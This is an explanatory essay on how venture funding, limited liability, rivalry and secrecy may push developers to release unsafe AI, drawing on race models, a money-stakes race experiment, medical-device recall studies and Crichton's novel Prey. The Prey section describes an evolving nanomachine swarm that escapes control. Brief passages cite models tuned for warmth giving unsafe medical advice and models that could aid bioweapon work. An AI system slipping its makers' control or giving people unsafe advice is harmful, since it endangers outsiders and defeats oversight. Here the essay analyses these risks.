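# Investor pressure and corporate secrecy as causes of unsafe AI releases, in fiction and in practice

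## How investors, rivals and secrecy can affect a release

The developer of an AI system usually decides for itself when the system is ready for the public. Critics argue that companies launch systems before their own engineers understand them, because investors want growth, a competitor is close behind, and nobody outside the company can see the test results. Novelists described this kind of release before the AI industry was large. In Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), a start-up short of money releases a swarm of microscopic machines and loses control of it. Regulators, claimants and former employees have since made similar accusations about self-driving cars, chatbots and frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

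The accusation combines three causes. Managers may need to impress investors before the cash runs out, they may fear that a rival will get to market first, and they may hide what they know from customers, regulators and journalists. A company with plenty of cash may still rush to beat a rival, and a company with no rival may still launch early because it is running out of money. Secrecy gives nobody a reason to release anything, but it can keep people from learning about a problem in time to stop a release.

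### How a start-up gets its money

Renée Jones, a law professor, ran the corporate finance division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share markets, from 2021 to 2023. She describes the usual path of a start-up in a Legal Talk Network podcast interview, *We need to rein in Silicon Valley unicorns says law prof* (2026). A founder begins with savings, then perhaps money from friends and family. If the business looks capable of growing very large, it attracts venture capital firms, professional investors in young companies who expect a few large successes to pay for many failures. They invest over several funding rounds, in each of which the company sells new shares at an agreed price. Years later they turn their shares into cash, either by selling the whole company to a bigger one or through an initial public offering (IPO), when the general public can first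 buy the shares on a stock exchange.

The share price in a round implies a valuation for the whole company. If investors pay $20 million for a fifth of the shares, the valuation is $100 million, even though nobody has offered to buy the company for that amount. The small size of each round matters more for a release date than the valuation does. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) explains that investors do not fund the whole business plan at the start. They provide enough money for the next twelve to twenty-four months, which the industry calls the "runway", and agree with the founders on milestones to reach before the next round. One study the paper cites found a median gap of fourteen months between rounds. Existing investors can refuse to invest again, and their refusal puts off others, who assume that the insiders know of a problem. A founder who has five months'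 cash left and whose milestone is a product launch has a strong reason to launch.

Whether investors want a risky launch depends on how their fund makes money. Broughman and Wansley report figures that a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz obtained from a large backer of venture funds, which show that about 6% of investments produced about 60% of returns. A fund that puts equal sums into twenty start-ups, loses everything on nineteen and gets back sixty times its money on the last triples its money overall. If all twenty companies had grown at 5% a year, the fund would have done far worse, and its managers would struggle to raise another. Scott Kupor, also of Andreessen Horowitz, concludes that "you can't de-risk your way to a winning venture fund". The managers' pay also encourages risk, because they typically receive 2% of the fund each year and 20% of its profits but bear no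 share of its losses.

Founders are in a different position, because each has one company and most of their wealth is in it. Broughman and Wansley think that investors want bigger gambles and founders hold back. In their view, economists' traditional account of venture investors as supervisors who keep founders honest and hard-working gets risk backwards. Investors persuade founders to gamble partly through the terms of the shares. They usually have the right to take their money out first, so if they put in $20 million and the company later sells for $20 million, the founders get nothing. Founders therefore gain little unless the company is a huge success.

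The evidence for actual pressure is thinner than the theory. Broughman and Wansley had no access to private meetings, so they relied on investors' public statements and on patterns across many start-ups. Their most vivid case is Zenefits, an insurance start-up. Its chief executive recalled telling the investor on his board that he planned to hire 20 sales staff by the end of 2014, and the investor replying that the figure should be five times higher. This is a founder's recollection, and it concerns hiring rather than a product release. Investors have also lost much of their formal control. In 2002 they controlled 37.3% of boards after a start-up's first large venture round, but by 2017 they controlled only 10.1%. So where the pressure exists, it probably comes less from investors' instructions than from founders' knowledge that they will soon have to ask for money again.

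US start-ups raised $412.7 billion in venture capital in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and $355.9 billion of that went to AI companies, according to *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey by the data firm PitchBook and the investors' trade association, the NVCA. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*, citing PitchBook, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, took over 60% of all the venture money committed to US start-ups in those six months. Their individual rounds suggest a lower share. OpenAI closed $122 billion and Anthropic $30 billion in the first quarter, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*, and Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second. These rounds total $217 billion, which is 53% of all the money raised and 61% of the money that went to AI companies.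 The amount of new money was smaller still, because investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's second-quarter round earlier. By the end of September, the year's total had reached $515.8 billion, according to the NVCA, with 82.7% going to AI companies.

Sums like these could speed up or delay a release, and the totals don't show which effect is stronger. Anthropic's valuation before new investment rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months. PitchBook-NVCA's analysts warn that companies that raised money at such prices "need to show fast growth" or risk a "down round", meaning a sale of shares at a lower price than last time. They add that the time between rounds has shrunk, especially for AI companies. But a company that investors are eager to fund can afford six more months of testing much more easily than one with five months' cash.

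### Limited liability and the release date

Owners may also prefer an early release because of limited liability, which means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does. This would apply even to a company with plenty of cash and no competitors.

A start-up must either release a product now or test it for six more months. If it releases now, there is a 30% chance that the company ends up worth $5 billion (otherwise it is worth nothing) and a 5% chance that the product does $20 billion of harm to other people. If it waits, a competitor may take the market, so the chance of success falls to 20%, but testing finds most of the faults and reduces the chance of harm to 1%. Success and harm are independent.

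The owners collect $5 billion only if the product succeeds and does no harm. If it succeeds and does harm, damage claims take the company's entire value, the owners get nothing, and $15 billion of the damage goes unpaid. Releasing now is therefore worth about $1.43 billion to the owners (0.30 × 0.95 × $5 billion), and waiting is worth $0.99 billion (0.20 × 0.99 × $5 billion). For society as a whole, the harm counts in full, whoever pays for it. Releasing now is worth $0.5 billion to society (0.30 × $5 billion − 0.05 × $20 billion), and waiting is worth $0.8 billion (0.20 × $5 billion − 0.01 × $20 billion).

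| | Release now | Test for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a company worth $5bn | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of $20bn of harm to others | 5% | 1% |
| Expected value to the owners | $1.43bn | $0.99bn |
| Expected value to society | $0.5bn | $0.8bn |

The owners would rather release now and society would rather wait for testing, although everyone agrees on the odds. Waiting lowers the company's expected value by $0.5 billion and prevents $0.8 billion of expected harm, of which the owners would have borne only about $65 million. The owners would test only if the chance of success stayed above roughly 28.8%, a drop of little more than one percentage point, while society would accept a fall to 14%.

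Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof", because it can't fully compensate its victims even if a court orders it to. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of how insurers might discipline AI developers, Trout (2025) reports that studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that such companies take less care. He also notes that a company with few assets may spend more freely on precautions, since the money might otherwise go to claimants. That effect weakens as the chance of harm gets smaller, so it gives little reassurance about rare disasters.

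How closely real AI developers resemble the one in the example depends on their size. Trout asked which of them a $20 billion liability would bankrupt, choosing that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would all survive it. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably would not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money. When he wrote, investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By mid-2026 they valued it at $965 billion, and although a valuation is not cash, its owners now have far more to lose from a $20 billion claim than the owners in the example. For them the distortion returns only if the harm is much larger or if no court makes them pay. The second case is a real possibility. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review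 with advisers from over 30 countries, point out that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users.

The example also understates the benefit of success, because it counts only the company's value and customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. If a success brought them more than $3 billion of extra benefit, the early release would be better for society too. This is the simplest economic argument for speed, and it is a good one for medical tools and other products that save lives. Its strength in a given case depends on how much customers would lose by waiting six months or buying from another company.

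### What defenders of fast release reply

Venture funding can also pay for safety testing, as its defenders point out, though it doesn't oblige a company to do any. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that is short of money may never run such tests. Some investors have backed safety directly. In a short review of four venture firms, Adekoya (2025) notes that Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital invested in Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion and whose declared mission is to develop superintelligence safely. But few venture firms have a public policy on AI safety, and Adekoya quotes Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, dismissing AI safety regulation as a "negative, risk-aversion frame".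 Adekoya relied on public statements and lobbying, which are weak evidence of what these investors ask for in board meetings.

The argument about rivals is sharper because some investors recommend the behaviour that critics fear. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture investor, coined the word "blitzscaling" for "prioritizing speed over efficiency in the face of uncertainty". He advises founders to beat competitors to market with "embarrassing" products and to "let fires burn", which means neglecting long-term risks until they threaten the company's survival. This may be sound advice for a payments app or a social network, but it is a poor fit with limited liability, because a risk that harms only outsiders may never threaten the company.

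Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off: a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's answers between rounds. "Competitive dynamics", defined as an AI race that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 10% or less if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. These figures are averaged opinions, and the definition already assumes that racing leads to unsafe releases, so the study cannot confirm that it does.

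Trout finds support in economic theory for the opposite view, that competition makes products safer because customers pay for reliability. The effect is limited, because buyers punish a company for accidents that happen to them. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files will lose subscribers, but one that helps a stranger attack a hospital may lose none. In the example above, the harm falls on others and does not affect the chance of success. If it fell on customers, testing might well raise the chance of success above 28.8%, the level at which the owners would choose to wait. This defence of competition also depends on openness. Trout reports that the less customers can see of how safe a product is, the further a company's care tends to fall below the efficient level.

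A developer under pressure may also argue that a rival would release anyway. Whether this excuses a release depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is that criminals will gain a new ability, and the rival's product would give them the same ability a week later, the cautious company would prevent almost no harm by waiting and would lose its market. But if the danger comes from faults in each company's own product, a second careless release adds another chance of disaster, so the rival's recklessness doesn't weaken the case for testing. All competitors also face the same temptation to excuse themselves by pointing to one another, a problem that economists have studied with formal models of races.

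Secrecy has grown partly because the law changed. Until 2012 a private company with 500 shareholders had to register with the SEC and start publishing information about itself. Congress then raised the threshold to 2,000 and stopped counting shares held by employees. Jones told Legal Talk Network that the usual time from founding to public listing used to be four to seven years and has since grown to as much as twenty. Private start-ups valued at $1 billion or more, known as "unicorns", numbered about 40 when the word appeared in 2013 and now number more than 1,500. As a warning, she cites Theranos, which claimed to run dozens of tests on a single drop of blood. The product never worked, and some employees knew it. Jones thinks the investors and directors would have demanded proof if they had expected the company to go public.

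*Unicorniphobia* (Platt, 2023) observes that the largest US companies now fall under two sets of rules. Listed companies publish regular reports on their business, finances and governance, and face short-sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls), analysts and private lawsuits. Large private companies escape nearly all of this. A 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a corporate-law site at Columbia University, argues that someone who uncovers misconduct at a listed company can profit by trading its shares, but few people trade shares in private companies, so fewer people investigate them. The post concedes that nobody has yet shown that unicorns, private start-ups valued at $1 billion or more, misbehave more often than listed companies. A more optimistic essay in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, *Time Enough for Counting*, follows the first 32 unicorns and suggests, as a preliminary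 hypothesis, that private bargains among founders, employees and investors are working well enough without ambitious new regulation. Those bargains protect the people who make them, but outsiders, such as a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, have no part in them.

AI developers' secrets go beyond finance. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know which safety problems came up in training and how a model did on internal tests, and that much of this never reaches outsiders, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for a stock exchange listing. Listing would help only in part, because the prospectus each company would have to publish beforehand describes the risks to people who buy its shares.

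The most interesting defence of early release is that a system in public use is in one respect less secret than one in a laboratory, because thousands of strangers can find its faults while it is still weak and few people rely on it. Andreessen Horowitz has made a version of this argument, which Adekoya summarises as the claim that open AI ecosystems foster collective safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that provides some evidence for the premise, though they do not draw the conclusion. In the study, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Pre-release testing would have missed the problem. The argument works for faults that show up often, do limited damage and can be repaired. It fails for the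 $20 billion kind, because the disaster may be the first sign of the fault. It also depends on the company listening to the reports and withdrawing the product if necessary.

Most real releases mix these causes, and four questions help to separate them. Who wanted the release, and why? A launch just before a funding round suggests pressure from investors, and one days after a competitor's announcement suggests rivalry. What did people inside the company know beforehand? A fault that no test could have found is much weaker evidence against the developer than a written warning that a manager overruled. Whom did the company withhold information from, and could that person have stopped the release? Lastly, what happened after the release? Outcomes are a poor guide to whether a decision was sound. In the example, the company that tests for six months still does $20 billion of harm one time in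 a hundred, and the company that rushes avoids that harm nineteen times in twenty.

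## What race models, an experiment and recall records show

It is hard to test on real companies whether competition causes unsafe releases, because nobody can rerun a product launch without the rival. Researchers have instead used mathematical models, a game played for small sums of money, and public records of faulty products. These give some support to the claim that competition causes unsafe releases, and much less to the claim that investor pressure does.

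### A race between two teams

A race model is a mathematical model in which competing developers trade safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

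A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost the market has an enmity close to 1, because limited liability means its owners would lose their investment and no more in either case.

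The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If skill ranges from 0 to 10, a weak team can rarely catch a strong one that way, but if it ranges from 0 to 1, a weak team can catch almost any other team.

For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the pair of choices from which neither team gains by changing its own safety level alone. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

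Suppose neither team knows how skilled either of them is. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which here is ε/2. Beating a rival with the same safety level is worth s × e more than losing to it, so with e = 1 the expected gain is sε/2. But the team would already have won half the time, and in those cases the chance of disaster rises by ε, an expected loss of ε/2. At complete safety (s = 1) the gain and loss are equal, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster. If µ were smaller, lowering safety would raise the chance of winning by more, and both teams would settle at s = µ/2.

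If each team knows its own skill but not its rival's, in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half its skill. Weaker teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning and so lose little by doing so. For example, a team with skill 1.5 chooses a safety level of 0.75, and a team with skill 1.2 chooses 0.6. The stronger team wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 33%.

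If both teams know both skills, only the gap between them matters. The weaker team can match the leader's score by taking fewer precautions, so the leader lowers its safety until the weaker team no longer finds this worthwhile. With e = 1, that happens when the leader's safety level equals the gap. Skills of 1.5 and 1.2 leave a gap of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the weaker team had a skill of only 0.4, the gap would be 1.1, and the leader could be completely safe. Averaged over all pairs of skills, the chance of disaster is 42%.

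The same formulas give the chance of disaster in other races:

| Race | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

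The 0% figures describe ignorance more than secrecy, because a company that guards its secrets still knows roughly how good its own systems are. Comparing teams that know only their own skill with teams that know everyone's is a better way to measure the effect of secrecy. In the worked case, secrecy lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 33%. But when enmity is halved and skill counts for little, secrecy raises the chance from 42% to 56%. So secrecy can reduce the danger in a race between bitter rivals, but it doesn't do so in every race.

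It also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their model, a lead improves a state's chance of winning more when the race is more "decisive". A state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95% of the time at 10. They found that a race is less dangerous when everyone's abilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals who learn that the gap between them is wide cut fewer corners, and this outweighs the extra corner-cutting by rivals who learn that they are close. Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, in which American fear of a German bomb favoured speed over safety. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known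 that the Germans would fail.

Several companies sell comparable AI models in 2026, so being first appears to matter less than it would in a race with one finishing line. Developers who expect a breakthrough to settle the competition may still behave as if they were in such a race.

Both models deal with secrecy about progress, but critics of AI companies worry more about secrecy about faults. In the models, every team knows exactly how dangerous its product is, and there are no customers or regulators to deceive. The argument for hiding progress from competitors therefore doesn't justify hiding test results from the public. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

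### A race game played for money

The teams in these models calculate perfectly, but people don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han had volunteers play a race for real money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs.

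Each player ran an imaginary company racing another for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

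At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players had a strong incentive to play Unsafe at least once. In a nine-round game against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

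The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported none of them. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players who accepted bigger gambles in a separate test were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. The researchers later added a group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

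Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that after an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

They also report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which they attribute to fear of falling behind. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect is statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048) only if the analysis controls for the player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that those ahead were more likely to choose it again. The effect of being behind is also difficult to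 separate from the effect of the opponent's behaviour, because in this game a player is behind exactly when the opponent has chosen Unsafe more often.

A laboratory game can show that a mechanism works on people when the rules reward it. In this one, a rival's risk-taking predicted players' choices better than the size of the penalty did, which suggests that larger fines alone may not slow a race. The game can't show how often companies behave this way. A company's release decision passes through engineers, lawyers and a board, takes months, and affects the company's reputation, whereas the players were anonymous. The setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game left out harm to outsiders. Because every player had a rival, the experiment also did not measure how much rivalry itself adds to risk-taking.

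Theorists disagree about how trailing competitors behave. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled rival states and found that a trailing state often holds back. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Real launches by companies that were behind, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Google's Bard and xAI's Grok, are a more direct test.

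### When competition pays for safety

Precautions in a race take time, whereas *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market in which they cost money. One provider sells access to a language model to several companies that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, and each company then negotiates its own fee. The companies then decide how much extra training to pay for themselves before competing for customers. If a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the travel agency faces the fines or lost reputation, and the provider bears none of the loss directly.

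A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its competitors. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, its safety spending benefits the industry as a whole less than it benefits the company. Each company therefore spends more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. Suppose five companies sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles. By Tsoy's formulas, the level of safety training is then 53% above the one that maximises the industry's profit, unless the provider has already done more than the companies want.

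That is a comparison with what a cartel would choose, and adding competitors can still lower the level of safety training. In the same example, going from two companies to five lowers it by 17%, because each company sells less and has less profit to protect.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it collects, through its fees, only part of the money a safer model saves its customers. It may therefore spend less on safety than the customers would jointly be willing to pay for. Each customer bargains alone, so nobody arranges a joint payment.

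Tsoy reaches a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because their models make different assumptions about what a developer gives up by being cautious and who bears the losses from an accident. In Armstrong's model, every precaution slows a team down, and coming second can be worth nothing. Tsoy's companies have no finish line, and whoever deploys a faulty system bears the losses. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, which fits a shop's chatbot much better than a frontier model. A frontier developer is like Tsoy's provider, which may spend too little, but it may also be racing other developers. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it leaves out that race. The result is therefore little reassurance about the companies whose mistakes could do the most harm.

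### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices are among the few AI products with a public record of what went wrong after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of the AI-enabled devices it has cleared and of the recalls that follow. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study in JAMA Health Forum by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), matched the two lists in November 2024. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment for clinical testing, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of any recall were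 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device, though the margin of error is wide, from 2.4 to 14.6.

Tinglong Dai and his co-authors write that this "may reflect investor-driven pressure for faster launches" and ask for further study. Dai told Healthcare Brew (2025) that investors want to see new AI devices cleared year after year, and that he had expected listed companies to manage risk better. The suggestion is plausible, but it fits poorly with the argument that venture funding and secrecy cause early releases. Many private companies have investors too, and they publish far less about themselves. If dwindling cash and a lack of scrutiny were the main causes of hasty launches, private makers should have had more recalls per device, but they had far fewer.

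The number of devices in use may explain much of the gap. A fault is more likely to come to light in a machine that thousands of hospitals own than in one that ten own. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, and their figures suggest that it matters. Listed companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, and their average recall covered about seven times as many units as a private company's. Comparing recalls per unit in use would be much fairer.

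Listed companies may also make different kinds of device from private ones. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found recalls for 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware, against 2.1% of those that were software alone. A scanner can fail in ways that a program for reading scans cannot. If large listed manufacturers sell more scanners, some of their extra recalls are due to hardware rather than haste. Neither study can settle this, because Ren and colleagues did not compare listed with private makers, and Lee and colleagues did not separate hardware from software.

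Dai told MedTech Dive that another explanation is the FDA's 510(k) route, through which nearly all of these devices reached the market. A manufacturer using it must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already cleared, and usually needs no clinical trial. Among recalled devices, 78% of those from established listed companies, 97% of those from smaller listed companies and 40% of those from private companies had no clinical validation. Weak testing could well cause recalls, but it can't account for the whole difference between listed and private companies, because private companies used the same route and the odds of 5.9 remain after adjusting for validation.

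*Financing Decisions and Product Introductions of Private and Publicly Traded Firms* reports that when a national coverage approval opened up a market, listed companies raised more money than private ones and then launched more products. The listed companies may have launched more because they were better able to pay for expansion, without any pressure from shareholders.

Recalls are also a poor measure of faults. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that most recalls are voluntary and that the term covers corrections as well as removals. A careful company that reports every software fix can therefore look worse than a careless one that reports none.

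The better evidence of a financial motive concerns this decision to announce. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examined 2,144 recalls by 50 listed device makers between 2002 and 2015, and notes that companies often wait long after learning of a defect. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Device recall delays linked to CEO stock shares, study finds*, chief executives who owned more of their company were slower to recall, and two more percentage points of ownership were associated with 26 more days of delay. This is a correlation, and most of the devices were not AI. The delays also came after release, when the company knew about the fault and patients did not.

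## Michael Crichton's Prey: a start-up releases its swarm

Michael Crichton's *Prey* went on sale in November 2002 and spent four weeks at the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list, according to the book's page on his official website. Like *Jurassic Park*, the novel he is best known for, it is about people who lose control of something they have made. They work for Xymos, a Silicon Valley start-up in nanotechnology, the engineering of objects about a thousand times smaller than the width of a human hair. The narrator, Jack Forman, is an out-of-work programmer whose wife, Julia, is a vice-president there. Although a novel can't show how often real companies act as Xymos does, Crichton gives enough detail about money and deadlines for a reader to work out which of them led to the swarm's release.

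### A camera that the wind blew apart

For two years Xymos has been building a flying camera for the US military. SuperSummary's *Prey*, a chapter-by-chapter study guide, describes it as a cloud of tiny particles that would act together as one camera and let bullets pass through. Xymos uses bacteria to make the particles, because a machine that assembled them atom by atom would need longer than the universe has existed. Its engineers choose a strain of *E. coli* because it is cheap to grow and scientists know it well. When Jack finds out, he worries that the strain could live inside people.

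In his *New York Times* review of the novel, Jim Holt traces the disaster to deliberate decisions by the company, such as using engineered bacteria, making the particles power themselves, and giving them a learning algorithm so that they could solve problems together. Entelligence's blog post *distributed intelligence and nano technology* (2007) reprints the review.

The camera fails because the wind scatters the particles. According to the study guide, the Department of Defense has cancelled the contract and Xymos has six weeks to save it, but according to Kirkus Reviews' *PREY*, the Pentagon is only about to withdraw. The physicist Freeman Dyson, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2003, says Xymos loses its Army funding and Julia then tries to turn the camera into a medical scanner for civilian customers.

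In Crichton's *Prey*, Xymos is trying to raise another $20 million of venture capital on the first day of the story. Julia gets home late because she is sending a demonstration by satellite to investors in Asia and Europe. Jack explains that venture capitalists have lost interest in nanotechnology after ten years of losing money on products that never left the laboratory. Julia tells him that Xymos is days away from a commercial prototype, and he doesn't quite believe her.

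The demonstration video promotes the medical use. SuperSummary describes a test subject being injected with microscopic cameras that show his internal organs to prospective investors. Even a genuine video could mislead them, because the cameras face no wind inside the body, so investors would learn nothing about the fault that had put the military contract in danger.

Xymos then releases a swarm into the Nevada desert on purpose. Jack learns this only at the end, when he finds an email to Julia from Ricky Morse, who runs the desert laboratory. According to SuperSummary, the email shows that Julia and Ricky planned the release, hoping the swarm would evolve its own solution to the wind problem. The roboticist Robin Murphy (2019), in *Prey (2002)*, sees a second motive, that the company expected to avoid regulation and accountability in the desert. In Dyson's account, by contrast, Julia lets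 the swarm out after the particles have infected her and begun to control her mind. The email makes it hard to blame the release on her illness alone, because it shows two managers planning it for a business reason.

The release works as an engineering experiment. By the time Jack first sees the swarm, it has been running on its own for ten days and can stay together in the wind, sinking lower when a gust comes. It can also reproduce, and Jack watches it kill a rabbit. Ricky wants Jack's help getting it back, but Jack decides the only option is to destroy it. Ricky resists because without the swarm he has no camera to offer the military.

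### What Xymos hid from its own consultant

Jack is there because he wrote PREDPREY, the program that Xymos adapted to control the particles. Holt notes that Xymos had licensed it without Jack's knowledge. An associate of Jack's former boss hires him as a consultant, and he flies to the plant with three public-relations men, who have instructions not to leave the helicopter.

Ricky tells Jack, a consultant, that the swarm escaped by accident. He says contractors failed to fit filters in one of the plant's four main vents, and the plant blew contaminants into the desert air for three weeks. The lie is convincing because it explains everything Jack can see, and it presents the managers' decision as the builders' mistake. It also makes the problem seem smaller than it is. If Jack had known that Xymos wanted the swarm to evolve, he would have asked at once how far it had evolved.

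Ricky then withholds the code. SuperSummary recounts how Jack asks to see the swarm's program and finds an unfamiliar command and a gap where the important part should be. Ricky says he will have to look for it. The swarms attack almost immediately, and two of Jack's former colleagues die. Later that afternoon, a swarm forms a copy of the head and shoulders of Mae Chang, a biologist on the team. Jack realises that particles built as Ricky described could not do this, so nobody has told him how they really work. Because of this secrecy, people go outside without knowing what they face, though it did not cause the release, which had already happened.

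Jack has been through a cover-up before. At his previous company, MediaTronics, the chief executive, Don Gross, put him in charge of computer security after a theft of source code. Jack told Gross he would not monitor Gross's computer, but he did, and found that Gross was selling software cheaply to foreign distributors and taking "consultant fees" into an account in the Cayman Islands. Jack's lawyer told him he had a legal duty to report a crime, and then, as a friend, advised him to resign and say nothing. Jack thought the investors ought to know and told a member of the board, who turned out to be part of the scheme. The company fired him the next day for gross negligence and misconduct.

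To collect his severance pay, Jack had to sign a pile of non-disclosure agreements. He then went to ten interviews in ten days and got no job, because someone had spread a rumor that he was a troublemaker who took bribes. MediaTronics was a private company, so it made sense for Jack to tell the board member, and he had no way of knowing that the man was involved. In this episode the investors are the victims of secrecy, which makes it harder to read the novel as an attack on them. Gross was also hiding fraud, and nobody outside the company was in physical danger.

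### Why nobody could predict the swarm from its code

Murphy defines a swarm in robotics as a large number of identical robots with no central control. They coordinate loosely, often without being aware of one another, through indirect signals like the scent trails of ants. MediaTronics had used a program modelled on ants to route calls through a telephone network. Each ant leaves scent as it walks and tends to follow the strongest trail it finds. Ants that take a shorter path return sooner, so scent builds up faster on that path and attracts more ants, until most of the colony is using the shortest route, even though the rule each ant follows does not involve distance.

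Programmers call this emergent behaviour. It is hard to foresee from the rule alone, so one normally has to run the program to find out what happens. The result can also change with the surroundings, so a laboratory test shows only what the agents do in that laboratory. Swarms are also easily distracted, because agents that influence one another may lose track of the task. Jack wrote PREDPREY to prevent this, modelling it on hunting animals because hungry predators are hard to distract.

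Xymos added evolution to these rules. Particles that cope badly with the desert disappear and the more successful ones reproduce, so each generation differs a little from the last. After enough generations, the program running outside is no longer the one on Ricky's monitor, and Jack could not have worked out what he was facing even from a complete copy of the original code.

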